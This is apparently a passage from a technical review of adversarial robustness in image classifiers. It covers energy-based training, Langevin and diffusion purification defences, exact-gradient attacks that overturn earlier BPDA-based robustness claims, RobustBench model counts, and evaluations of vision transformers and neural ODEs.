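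A flat energy doesn't by itself make a classifier robust. Subtracting $\log \sum_i \exp(z_i(x))$ from each logit of any fragile classifier makes its energy exactly zero for every image, but leaves its predictions and adversarial examples unchanged. The freedom to shift all of an image's logits by the same amount, which lets a JEM learn an energy, also lets that energy be smooth while the class boundaries stay close to the images.

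Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits 10 and 0, and the first class is correct. The energy is about −10. One attack lowers the first logit to −0.1, which changes the label and raises the energy to −0.64. Another raises the second logit to 10.1, which also changes the label but lowers the energy only to −10.74. An energy that varies little around the image would rule out the first attack but not the second, which slightly raises the image's likelihood under the model.

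A flat energy can give partial protection. When the model is confident, the energy nearly equals the negative of the correct class's logit, so keeping the energy flat keeps that logit steady. The attacker then has to raise a wrong class's logit instead of lowering the correct one.

Grathwohl and colleagues had a related idea, that adversarial examples lie in regions of low density, where the classifier has had little training. For this to help, unusual images would have to receive reliably higher energy. Knopov tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 by comparing its average energy for CIFAR-10 images with its average for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. At five of seven checkpoints in one training run, the house numbers had the lower average. If energy often fails to separate these two datasets, it is unlikely to be a reliable way to detect changes of a few colour levels in a photograph.

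### Adversarial training as a change to the energy

The connection also runs in the other direction. Let $E(x, y) = -z_y(x)$ be the energy of an image together with a label. The cross-entropy loss is then

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = E(x, y) - E(x).$$

An attack raises the difference between an image's energy with its correct label and its overall energy. Adversarial training lowers this difference on the attacked image $\tilde{x}$, so it tends to lower the energy of $\tilde{x}$ with its correct label and raise the overall energy of $\tilde{x}$. JEM training has a similar contrast, since it lowers the energy of real images and raises that of samples. According to Jiang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues first demonstrated this link, and Mirza and colleagues (2024) used it to study how targeted and untargeted attacks affect the energy differently.

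PGD adversarial training and JEM training use different images, although Yang and Ji argue that the similarity between the two procedures is why energy-based training should make a classifier more robust. PGD changes a training image by at most $\varepsilon$ to make its correct label less likely. JEM's sampler starts from the buffer or from noise and lowers the energy without regard to the label, with no limit on how far the image can change. JEM training therefore doesn't specifically train the network on images within 8/255 of a photograph.

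Jiang and colleagues measured the average difference in energy between clean images and their attacked versions. It was 10.18 for a standard classifier, 5.93 for JEM, 2.66 for SADA-JEM, 1.46 for a network trained on PGD examples and 1.01 for one trained with TRADES. Each model in this list is also more accurate under PGD than the one before it, from 0.06% for the standard classifier to 56.10% for the TRADES network.

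They conclude that aligning the energies makes a network robust, but part of the correlation between the two follows from how the energy is defined. Their plots use the energy of an image with a label, which is the negative of that label's logit. Successful attacks often lower the correct logit, so the energy difference partly measures how well the attack worked. The difference also depends on the scale of the logits, so multiplying every logit by ten would make it ten times as large without changing any prediction.

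The cross-entropy loss doesn't determine the overall energy either. In the two-class example, both attacks produce a loss of 0.74, but the energies of the attacked images differ by about 10. Adversarial training may well change the energy in practice, but its loss doesn't constrain an attacked image to any particular energy.

### Hybrids of the two

Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, trained JEM++ on 15-step PGD examples. They say this made the model more robust and its training more stable, but they give no support for the robustness claim because they report only image generation results, not robust accuracies. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images resemble real ones, improved from 48.25 to 41.17 with energy-based sampling.

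Other hybrids change the sampler or the loss. DAT (Yin et al.) replaces Langevin dynamics with PGD in a two-stage training scheme, and Knopov reports that it reaches an FID of about 9. JEAT (Zhu et al.) adds adversarial examples directly to JEM training. WEAT (Mirza et al.) reinterprets TRADES as an energy-based model.

EB-JDAT, the hybrid of Jiang and colleagues, has three terms in its loss: the cross-entropy for adversarial examples, a term that reduces the difference in energy between clean and attacked images, and the usual JEM term. The method makes each adversarial example by taking five steps towards higher energy within a radius of 8/255. The table gives the percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 that Jiang and colleagues report, with AutoAttack at 8/255. The networks trained without an energy term and the two EB-JDAT networks are all WideResNet-28-10s.

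| Method | Adversarial examples | Energy term | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | no | 96.10 | 0 |
| JEM | no | yes | 92.90 | 4.28 |
| SADA-JEM | no | yes | 96.03 | 29.63 |
| JEM++ | no | yes | 93.73 | 41.06 |
| JEAT | yes | yes | 85.16 | 28.43 |
| WEAT | yes | yes | 83.36 | 49.02 |
| AWP | yes | no | 82.67 | 51.90 |
| DHAT-CFA | yes | no | 84.49 | 54.05 |
| LAS-AWP | yes | no | 87.74 | 55.52 |
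| Better DM, 1 million generated images | yes | no | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| EB-JDAT with JEM++ | yes | yes | 90.30 | 64.78 |
| EB-JDAT with SADA-JEM | yes | yes | 90.37 | 66.12 |

JEAT and WEAT score below ordinary adversarial training, so adding energy-based training to adversarial training doesn't automatically help. EB-JDAT scores about 10 points above the best CNN trained without generated images and slightly above the CNN trained with a million of them. Its training took 32 to 67 hours on one graphics card, compared with an estimated 1,438 hours for Better DM.

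On CIFAR-100, the better EB-JDAT network scored 35.57%, compared with 30.93% for the best CNN adversarially trained without generated images and 35.65% for Better DM. On 100 ImageNet classes, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, EB-JDAT with JEM++ scored 32.40% and WEAT scored 24.52%.

Jiang and colleagues also state an AutoAttack accuracy of 68.76% on CIFAR-10 in their introduction, but in their results this figure is the accuracy under 20-step PGD.

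### What the energy terms add

Jiang and colleagues removed the terms of the loss from EB-JDAT with JEM++, with these results:

| Terms in the loss | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | FID | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy only | 88.95 | 62.96 | 173.53 | collapsed at epoch 41 |
| plus energy difference | 89.84 | 64.69 | 42.57 | stable |
| plus energy difference and JEM term | 90.37 | 64.61 | 39.67 | stable |

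The energy difference adds 1.7 points of robust accuracy, and the JEM term adds none. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since the first run collapsed at epoch 41 of 100. The energy terms help mainly by keeping training stable and allowing the network to generate images.

The score in the first row is also surprisingly high. Jiang and colleagues call this version standard adversarial training, yet it scores 7 points higher than the best CNN trained on adversarial examples without extra images. The lead can't come from the energy terms, because this version has none. It may come from how the method makes its adversarial examples, from other training choices, or from an attack that works poorly on these networks.

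Several of their checks suggest that the attack works. Accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy falls from 80.28% at 4/255 to 64.46% at 8/255 and 2.29% at 32/255. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 50 lowers accuracy by only 0.14 points. The gradient-free Square attack is weaker than APGD, as expected, and leaves accuracy at 70.72%.

Other results are less reassuring. Accuracy under the FAB attack is 90.52%, about the same as on clean images, so FAB found almost no adversarial examples. The same happened with k-winners-take-all and SODEF. Jiang and colleagues also list only the untargeted form of the DLR attack. On the TRADES network that Kang and colleagues used for SODEF, the targeted form brought accuracy more than 2 percentage points lower than the cross-entropy attack did.

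The scores are also slightly inconsistent. AutoAttack includes APGD, so its score can't be higher than APGD's. Yet APGD alone gives 64.46%, while the full AutoAttack score is 64.61% in one table and 64.78% in another. Separate training runs would explain this small difference.

The transfer test is the hardest to interpret. Attacks computed on another adversarially trained network left EB-JDAT with 39.06% accuracy, far below its 64.46% under white-box APGD. The paper doesn't state the transfer attack's radius, but it was probably larger than 8/255, because the TRADES network scored only 22.57% in the same test, compared with 56.10% under white-box PGD. If both attacks on EB-JDAT had used 8/255, its lower transfer accuracy would be a clear sign of masked gradients. Repeating the transfer test at 8/255 and adding a targeted margin-loss attack would help show how much of EB-JDAT's lead is real.

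## Cleaning images with an energy-based model before classifying them

Unlike JEM training, purification does not change the classifier. It uses an energy-based model to move each image towards lower energy before an ordinary, undefended classifier labels it. In 2020, the best-known defence of this kind had a reported accuracy of 54.90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about the same as a good adversarially trained network at the time. In 2026, an attack with exact gradients reduced the accuracy of nearly the same defence to 6.08%.

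### Why sampling should remove a perturbation

Purification repeats the Langevin step

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla E(x_k) + \tau\,\xi_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is fresh standard normal noise and $\tau$ sets the step size. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, used $\tau = 0.01$. Here the noise and the gradient have the proportions that Langevin dynamics requires, whereas JEM's sampler uses far too little noise.

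Suppose the energy around an image is a simple bowl, $E(x) = \|x - m\|^2/(2s^2)$, with $s = 0.2$. Each step multiplies the distance from the centre $m$ by $1 - \tau^2/(2s^2) = 0.99875$ and adds noise. After 10 steps, 99% of a perturbation is left, after 100 steps 88%, and after 1,500 steps 15%, so a short run removes very little of it.

The sampling noise only partly hides the remaining perturbation. A perturbation at 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74, and 15% of that is 0.27. In the bowl, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 in any single direction. The remaining shift can still affect the classification if the attacker has chosen the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive.

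More steps would shrink it further, but a real energy function has many bowls, and the noise eventually carries the image from one to another. In the long run, the distribution of sampled images doesn't depend on the starting image. This removes every trace of both the perturbation and the class, so a cat and a truck would produce the same distribution of outputs and the classifier could only guess.

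Purification therefore needs enough steps for the image to move freely within one low-energy region, but not so many that it leaves. These regions must also match the classifier's classes. Hill and colleagues trained the energy-based model and the classifier separately, and found that the regions and classes matched well enough without any special training.

### The defence with 1,500 steps

Hill and colleagues used a WideResNet-28-10 trained on clean images as the classifier and a small convolutional network with fewer than 700,000 parameters as the energy-based model. Energy-based models often generate realistic images in short runs, but in long runs they produce oversaturated images that the classifier can't recognise. Hill and colleagues prevented this by training theirs with Adam at first and then switching to SGD with a low learning rate.

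They first tested the defence against PGD attacks computed on the classifier without the purification. They ran the same test on JEM and on the earlier model by Du and Mordatch. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, first on clean images and then under attack at 8/255.

| Model | No purification | 10 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | 95.3 / 0.0 | 95.9 / 0.0 | 84.1 / 78.9 |
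| JEM | 92.8 / 9.3 | 90.9 / 12.6 | 75.5 / 23.8 |
| Du and Mordatch | 47.1 / 32.2 | 48.9 / 36.7 | 48.7 / 37.5 |

Ten steps made little difference to any of the models. With 1,500 steps, the new model removed the effect of most attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. The other two models gained much less, which Hill and colleagues attribute to the models' unrealistic long-run samples.

The sampling is random, so the same image can receive different labels in different runs. Hill and colleagues therefore averaged the classifier's logits over 150 runs. For many images, the label still varied when they averaged about 10 runs but was consistently correct when they averaged about 150.

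The drawback of averaging for the defender is that it removes most of the noise hiding what remains of a perturbation, but not the average shift the perturbation causes. It also makes the classifier effectively deterministic, which gives an attacker a fixed target.

In their main test, Hill and colleagues attacked the whole defence with BPDA, using 50 steps and five random restarts. The attack computed gradients as if purification returned the image unchanged, and averaged them over 15 runs. On the full test set of 10,000 images, the defence kept 54.90% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and 56.43% for TRADES. Hill and colleagues concluded that they had solved the long-standing problem of securing an ordinary classifier after training.

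In a separate test on 1,000 images, using 100 or fewer Langevin steps gave almost no robustness against the BPDA attack, and the benefit levelled off at about 2,000 steps.

They found that the sampling is just barely chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting images grow exponentially. The bowl picture is therefore too simple, because some differences grow instead of shrinking. They considered chaos an advantage because it prevents BPDA from producing informative gradients, but that argument should have raised doubts, since it describes masked gradients rather than real robustness.

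### What the approximate gradient leaves out

The exact gradient has to pass back through every Langevin step. Writing $H(x)$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the energy, the purified image depends on the original through

$$\frac{\partial x_K}{\partial x_0} = \Big(I - \tfrac{\tau^2}{2}H(x_{K-1})\Big)\cdots\Big(I - \tfrac{\tau^2}{2}H(x_0)\Big).$$

BPDA replaces this product with the identity matrix $I$. Each factor is very close to $I$ because $\tau^2/2$ is only 0.00005, but the product of all 1,500 can differ from $I$ much more.

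In the bowl, the product shrinks every direction to 15%, so BPDA gets the gradient's size wrong but its direction right, and PGD works just as well. The error matters when the energy curves more in some directions than in others. Suppose the sampling shrinks a change in one direction to 15% and leaves a change in another unchanged. If the classifier is equally sensitive to both, BPDA's gradient is the same size in both directions, while the exact gradient is 6.5 times as large in the second. BPDA therefore uses much of the allowed perturbation on changes that the purification mostly removes.

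The main reason for using BPDA was memory, because ordinary backpropagation needs more of it with every step. When Du and colleagues attacked a single CIFAR-10 image with ordinary backpropagation, a 16 GB graphics card ran out of memory beyond about 150 steps, a tenth of the number the defence uses.

The original model's activation function, leaky ReLU, was also an obstacle. It consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so the energy has a constant slope within each small region of image space, and its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Every factor in the product is then exactly $I$, and the "exact" gradient is the same as BPDA's. A perturbation that pushes the image into a region with a different slope does change the sampling, but the derivative doesn't reflect this change.

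Hill and colleagues had already noticed a sign of this kind of problem in the original evaluations of JEM and of Du and Mordatch's model. The attacks in those evaluations backpropagated through the Langevin steps, yet an attack that ignored those steps was at least as strong. Hill and colleagues suggested that the complicated second-order derivatives might be masking the gradient.

### The attack with exact gradients

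Du, Hill and Cai published their reassessment as a preprint in May 2026. Hill co-designed the defence, so the team was familiar with it.

Du and colleagues solved the memory problem by checkpointing. For 1,500 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, they kept about 37 MB of saved images and noise outside the graphics card, and the card's memory use stayed constant.

They also trained a new energy-based model with the same structure but a smooth activation function:

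$$a(x) = 0.51\,x + 0.49\sqrt{x^2 + 0.01^2} - 0.0049.$$

The activation function's slope rises from 0.02 to 1, as in a leaky ReLU, but gradually over a narrow range around zero. The second derivatives are therefore no longer zero, and the exact gradient includes the effect of the sampling.

The attack ran 100 steps of PGD or APGD on 510 CIFAR-10 images and averaged each gradient over 20 purification runs. This requires three million Langevin steps per image, not counting the recomputation. A full experiment took 4.5 days.

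Du and colleagues then validated the saved images by classifying each one from its average logits over 50 new purification runs. This takes 27 seconds per image instead of 13 minutes, because it doesn't repeat the attack. The table gives the smooth model's accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | Radius | 1 validation run | 50 validation runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.88 | 84.51 |
| PGD with BPDA | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 44.14 | 49.80 |
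| PGD, exact gradient | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 8.43 | 6.08 |
| APGD, exact gradient | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 7.84 | 6.08 |
| PGD with BPDA | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 63.33 | 73.13 |
| PGD, exact gradient | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 41.96 | 41.76 |

Replacing BPDA's approximate gradient with the exact one lowered accuracy under attack from 49.80% to 6.08% on the same model and images. Most of the robustness measured with BPDA was therefore due to the weakness of the attack. PGD and APGD gave the same result.

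More validation runs raised accuracy under the BPDA attack but lowered it under the exact attack, because averaging reinforces the result that most runs give. If an attacked image gets the correct label in 60% of runs, a majority vote over 50 runs is correct about 90% of the time. If it gets the correct label in only 40% of runs, the vote is usually wrong. Under BPDA, many images still got the correct label in most runs, while under the exact attack nearly all of them got it in fewer than half.

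The defence still had 41.76% accuracy under attacks with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, which are much weaker than attacks at 8/255. The TRADES network on which Kang and colleagues built SODEF had about 59% accuracy at the same $\ell_2$ radius without purification.

### How far the result reaches

The main limitation is that Du and colleagues attacked a model retrained with a smoother activation function, not the one Hill and colleagues published. The two performed similarly under BPDA with adaptive step sizes, where the retrained model scored 55.10% and the original 53.50%. Their clean accuracies were 84.51% and 81.12%. The smoother activation function therefore doesn't seem to have made the defence unusually weak.

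The original model has withstood every attack so far. If it is actually robust, the kinks in its activation function must provide the robustness, but kinks are better known for hiding gradients. An attacker could test the original model by computing perturbations on the smooth model and using them on the original, or by running the original forwards and taking the gradient from the smooth one. Du and colleagues don't report either test, and they leave models with non-smooth activations to future work.

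Du and colleagues also suggest that the smooth model is easier to attack because a leaky ReLU multiplies the gradient of negative inputs by 0.05, which can make the gradient tiny after several layers. But their smooth function has an even smaller slope of 0.02 for clearly negative inputs, so it should make this problem worse. The missing second derivatives are a better explanation.

The sample of 510 images is small, but this doesn't cast doubt on the main finding. The model classified 31 of them correctly under the exact attack and 254 under BPDA, with standard errors of about one and two percentage points respectively. The evaluation of the energy-based model covers only CIFAR-10, although Hill and colleagues had also claimed robustness on SVHN and CIFAR-100. There seems to be no published reply or independent replication yet.

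### A faster purifier trained to remove noise

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, objected that more than 1,000 sampling steps are too slow for practical use. They trained a network $s(x)$ to give the direction of purification directly, instead of computing it as the gradient of an energy. Training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a clean image $x$ to get $\tilde{x}$, and minimises

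$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^4}\,\big\|\tilde{x} + \sigma^2 s(\tilde{x}) - x\big\|^2,$$

so a step of length $\sigma^2$ along $s(\tilde{x})$ should recover the clean image. This method is called denoising score matching. Yoon and colleagues describe the result as an energy-based model, although the network never outputs an energy.

The defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the image, takes a few purification steps without further noise, and averages the classifier's output over 10 such runs. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial perturbation, which changes each colour value by at most 0.031. But together these changes can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about seven times the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction, so the noise may not hide their effect on the classifier.

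On CIFAR-10, the defence had 86.14% clean accuracy and 69.71% accuracy under BPDA with 100 attack steps and averaging over 15 noisy copies. A version without added noise had 76.87% accuracy under BPDA but only 47.6% under the gradient-free SPSA attack, which clearly suggests that BPDA was a poor attack on the purification steps. With noise, accuracy under SPSA was 80.80%, but this is weak evidence of robustness because gradient-free attacks generally do badly on randomised models.

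Croce and colleagues included this defence in the study that also retested SODEF. They pointed out that the attack didn't need BPDA, because every purification step is a forward pass through a network and backpropagation gives the exact gradient. With only 10 purification steps, this doesn't take much memory. Using 10 steps of APGD and averaging over 200 noisy copies, they reduced accuracy on 1,000 images to 33.7%, less than half the published figure.

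The underlying classifier has no robustness of its own, so the purification does add some. But the attack used only 10 steps, and a longer one might lower the score further. The defence also takes 176 times as long to classify an image as the classifier alone, and it was still less robust than a moderately sized adversarially trained network.

### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced energy-based models in most work on purification. The defence adds noise to the image, then uses the diffusion model to remove it. Du and colleagues applied their exact attack to two such defences, with the same classifier and 510 images as for the energy-based model. The continuous version treats noise removal as a differential equation with random terms, while the discrete version uses a fixed sequence of steps. Both used 100 steps. The table gives accuracies in per cent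 with 50 validation runs.

| Purifier | Clean | BPDA, 8/255 | Exact PGD, 8/255 | Exact APGD, 8/255 | Exact PGD, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 93.33 | 86.08 | 41.76 | 42.75 | 77.65 |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.79 | 76.47 | 35.48 | 35.29 | 68.23 |

BPDA barely worked here, so testing with it overstated the robustness of both defences by more than 40 points. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA's approximation fits diffusion purifiers badly because, unlike simple filters, they change even clean images considerably.

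Under the exact attack, both diffusion defences did much better than the energy-based model, which kept 6.08% accuracy. The generative models also differed in quality, so this doesn't show that energy-based models are worse than diffusion models in principle. When Du and colleagues used a discrete diffusion model trained on photographs of food, it kept only 7.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the energy-based model's score. A diffusion model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs kept 37.89%.

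*ADBM* (2024) had already attacked diffusion purifiers with exact gradients, combining checkpointing with averaging over many runs. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned whether attacks designed for adversarially trained networks suited purification. Their own, faster attack uses a shortened purification process to compute the gradient. In Du and colleagues' tests, it took about 4 minutes per image instead of 18 and left the continuous defence with 50.59% accuracy.

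Measured robustness depends almost as much on how an evaluator counts successful attacks as on the gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported 46.88% accuracy for the continuous defence. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and validated the saved images with 50 purification runs, accuracy was 61.57%. Some of the attack's original successes were probably chance errors in a single run.

Diffusion purifiers have the same trade-off as Langevin sampling. *DiffAttack* found that adding more noise lowers clean accuracy because the model reconstructs the image less faithfully, but adding very little leaves the defence easy to attack. A moderate amount gave the best robust accuracy.

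Researchers disagree about whether these defences remove the perturbation at all. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random numbers the defence will use. This attacker is stronger than the usual white-box one, who knows the model but can't predict its random choices. The paper concludes that the defences rely on randomness to evade the attack and have little ability to purify. The 42.75% is therefore a fair score against the usual white-box attacker, but it may depend on keeping the random numbers secret.

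Later evaluations of diffusion purifiers have adopted the stricter method. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes another purifier, notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of such models, and tests with 200 PGD steps, exact gradients and 20 runs per gradient. Attacks outside the usual norms reduce accuracy even further. In *TARO* (2026), two standard diffusion purifiers both had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack by Kassis and colleagues (2025), which makes smooth, low-frequency changes that resemble natural variation in an image.

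## Why these families were studied less than spatially modified CNNs

Many researchers have attacked ViTs since 2021, so ViTs aren't neglected. On the main public benchmark for CIFAR-10, they outnumber spatially modified CNNs. Neural ODEs and energy-based models are rare there, as are spatially modified CNNs. All of these groups are small compared with CNNs in general.

### Models on RobustBench

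RobustBench keeps a collection of models that anyone can download. For CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, Croce and colleagues list 76 models:

| Family | Models | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 72 | 60 are or contain WideResNets, including one undefended network for reference |
| ViT | 3 | Three sizes of XCiT |
| Neural ODE | 1 | A WideResNet-70-16 with an ODE block |
| EBM | 0 | – |

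None of the architecture labels mentions denoising, anti-aliasing or foveation, though a short label could leave such a change out.

The neural ODE on the list is a version of SODEF with 64.20% robust accuracy. Two WideResNet-70-16s without an ODE block, from 2020 and 2021, score 65.87% and 66.56%. Their training may differ from SODEF's, but the SODEF entry is not evidence that the ODE helps.

The benchmark's rules affect these counts. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output every time, and run no optimisation loop. Purification with Langevin dynamics breaks the last two rules, so its absence doesn't mean nobody has studied it. A JEM used as an ordinary classifier meets all three, and may be missing because its robust accuracy is low or because nobody submitted one.

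The collection is also somewhat out of date. In August 2025, the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms listed the benchmark's code as last changed on 31 March. The collection doesn't include the ViTs by Wu and colleagues, and it covers only CIFAR-10, where CNNs have done best. On ImageNet, transformers led RobustBench in 2024.

There seems to be no published count of papers by model family, though one would be a better measure of research effort. Croce and colleagues mention more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness without sorting them by architecture. In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues wrote that researchers had studied the robustness of ViTs less widely than that of CNNs, and cited four recent studies. That same year, Benz and colleagues listed several concurrent comparisons, so the gap was already closing.

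### What spatial changes to CNNs achieved

The spatial change with the strongest results is feature denoising. Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, observed that a perturbation that is tiny in the image can cause strong noise in a network's feature maps. They added blocks that average the features over all positions. In one version, the average at position $i$ is

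$$y_i = \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\theta(x_i)^\top \phi(x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right) x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the feature vector at position $j$, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned linear maps to vectors of length $d$. A 1 × 1 convolution processes the average, and the block adds the result to the original features. The formula is almost the same as self-attention, with $\theta(x_i)$ as the query, $\phi(x_j)$ as the key and the feature itself as the value. The most successful spatially modified CNN therefore already contains a form of attention.

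Xie and colleagues trained their networks adversarially on ImageNet and attacked them at a radius of 16/255. Their denoising network kept 55.7% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier defence. The same network without the denoising blocks scored only about three points less, so most of that lead came from better adversarial training. After 2,000 steps, the denoising network still had 42.6% accuracy and led the version without the blocks by about three points. The attacks aimed at randomly chosen wrong labels, and untargeted attacks would probably succeed more often.

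Research on shift invariance has mostly explained why CNNs are vulnerable, rather than making them more robust. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla et al., 2021) starts with a linear classifier. If its score must stay the same however the image shifts (with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other), every pixel must have the same weight, so the classifier can use only the image's average brightness.

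Suppose one class is a grey image with a white dot, and the other is the same image with a black dot in the same place. Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1, and let the image have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. An unrestricted classifier can use the dot's pixel alone, so an attacker has to change that pixel by 1. A shift-invariant classifier adds up all the pixels, so the attacker can cancel the dot by changing every pixel by 1/1,024, an $\ell_2$ distance of 1/32.

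Singla and colleagues extend this example to infinitely wide neural networks and report that shift invariance also reduces robustness in realistic networks trained on real datasets. The stripe experiment by Benz and colleagues is similar, but it compares whole architectures, which differ in more than shift invariance.

Ordinary CNNs are only partly shift invariant because they lower the resolution by skipping positions. If a row of features reads 1, 0, 1, 0 and the network keeps every second value, it gets all ones or all zeros, depending on where it starts. Anti-aliased pooling, which Zhang (2019) introduced in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, blurs the row first. With blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, every value becomes 0.5, so the network gets the same values from either starting point.

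The blur could make the network more robust by removing some high frequencies that an attacker might use. But it also makes the network more shift invariant, which should make it more vulnerable if Singla and colleagues are right. Zhang designed the method to keep predictions stable under small shifts, so its success at that is little evidence of how it affects adversarial robustness.

The third change imitates foveation, the retina's dense sampling at the centre of gaze and sparse sampling around it. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Vuyyuru and colleagues (2020) gave CNNs this kind of sampling and, separately, filters of several sizes at each distance from the centre. Each change improved robustness to small perturbations, and their checks found no masked gradients, but the results don't establish robustness at 4/255 or 8/255.

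Of these three lines of work, feature denoising has the best evidence of a gain at a large radius, but the gain was only a few points and depended on adversarial training.

### Foveation in a vision transformer

Foveation isn't limited to CNNs. FoveaTer, a transformer from 2021, looks at an image several times and chooses each new point of gaze from the attention weights of its last layer. Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, combined both ideas in a single pass through the network. Their Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT) adds two modules to each block of a DeiT:

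- The foveation module uses small convolutions to give each token information from larger and larger neighbourhoods, then builds the queries, keys and values from three such scales.
- The fixation module computes two scores for each token. If the first is higher, the block processes the token, and otherwise the token skips the block unchanged. Training pushes the share of processed tokens towards a chosen budget.

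Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that FDT, unlike a retina, treats all positions in an image alike. Despite its name, it doesn't blur the edges more than the centre.

FDT is reported to be 27% more robust than DeiT-S when both are trained on 100 ImageNet classes without adversarial examples. This is a relative gain in average accuracy, from 26.3% to 33.3%. The average covers twelve attacks and one test with random noise, which isn't an attack. Averaging also hides the worst case, which matters because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best.

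The table shows accuracies in per cent for five of the attacks, all at 8/255. The FDT columns give the model's target share of tokens to process.

| Attack | Steps | DeiT-S | FDT, 100% | FDT, 50% | FDT, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.9 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 75.4 |
| FFGSM | 1 | 21.9 | 34.7 | 24.9 | 32.0 |
| BIM | 10 | 6.5 | 11.8 | 17.9 | 41.5 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 10 | 8.9 | 7.1 | 15.2 | 46.7 |
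| APGD, targeted DLR | 10 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 22.0 | 54.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 16.6 |

FFGSM is a one-step attack with a random start, and BIM is another name for I-FGSM.

Akkaya and colleagues compare the 50% model with DeiT-S. At a radius of 8/255, the 50% model keeps 3.1% accuracy under MI-FGSM, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. The robust accuracy of DeiT-S is at most 0.9%. The 50% model's advantage is therefore about two points, and a stronger attack might remove it.

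The 20% model seems much more robust, but its scores suggest masked gradients. One step of FFGSM reduces its accuracy to 32.0%, while ten steps of APGD reduce it only to 46.7%. APGD is much stronger than FFGSM, as expected, on DeiT-S and on the FDT that processes all tokens. The order reverses only when FDT skips most of the tokens.

The fixation module is the likely cause. It makes an all-or-nothing choice to process or skip each token, so the gradient contains no information about how to change that choice. During training, FDT uses a smooth approximation that lets gradients pass through the choice, but Akkaya and colleagues computed their attacks without this approximation. An adaptive attack could use it for BPDA.

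The rest of the evaluation was also weak. Akkaya and colleagues mostly used the default settings of an attack library released by November 2022, and no iterative attack except Carlini–Wagner ran for more than ten steps. Carlini–Wagner could change the image by any amount, but DeiT-S kept 67.4% accuracy because the attack used a single fixed trade-off between success and size of change, without the usual binary search. Akkaya and colleagues didn't run a gradient-free attack or the full AutoAttack. There is therefore not yet good evidence that foveation makes a ViT robust at standard radii.

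### Timing, recipes and public weights

ViTs were studied less at first partly because they appeared only in 2020, seven years after the first report of adversarial examples in deep networks. Neural ODEs date from 2018 and the energy-based model JEM from 2019, so a late start can't explain the gap for those two families, since ViTs came later and soon received far more attention than either.

Another obstacle was the lack of good recipes for adversarially training ViTs. Aldahdooh and colleagues wanted to compare ViTs and CNNs after adversarial training but left this to future work because they couldn't do it fairly. They cited an earlier finding that adversarial training gave ViTs no advantage over large CNNs, possibly because ViTs needed more data or longer training. Fast training with one-step attacks could also cause catastrophic overfitting. Better recipes largely removed this obstacle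 in 2022.

Attack tools were less of an obstacle to studying ViTs. Aldahdooh and colleagues could run almost all their attacks from a standard software library because a ViT provides ordinary gradients. The same tools run on a neural ODE with an adaptive-step solver, but the resulting scores can be badly misleading. A reliable evaluation requires designing a further attack, which may discourage such studies, though this is an inference.

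The availability of trained models probably mattered too. Benz et al. and Aldahdooh et al. attacked ImageNet ViTs that others had already trained and published. Research on neural ODEs and EBMs has mostly used small images, and the few ImageNet experiments described earlier covered only some of the classes. Without a standard ImageNet model to download, each new group has to train its own first. No researcher cited here gives this explanation, but it is consistent with the rapid growth of ViT studies.

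### The cost of training

The computation required by the solver is a plausible reason why there are few robust neural ODEs, but the evidence is weak. DOPRI5 evaluates the learned function six times per step, so ten steps take 60 evaluations, compared with six for a residual network with six blocks. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs about eleven passes per batch, which raises the totals to about 660 for the neural ODE and 66 for the residual network. Rejected solver steps would increase the neural ODE's total.

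However, many neural ODEs avoid most of this computation. Ten fixed Euler steps need only ten function evaluations, and the ODE can be a small block at the end of a CNN. SODEF takes only about twice as long to classify an image as the network it extends. Solver time may discourage researchers from building large models made mostly of ODE blocks, but it doesn't explain why there are so few small ones.

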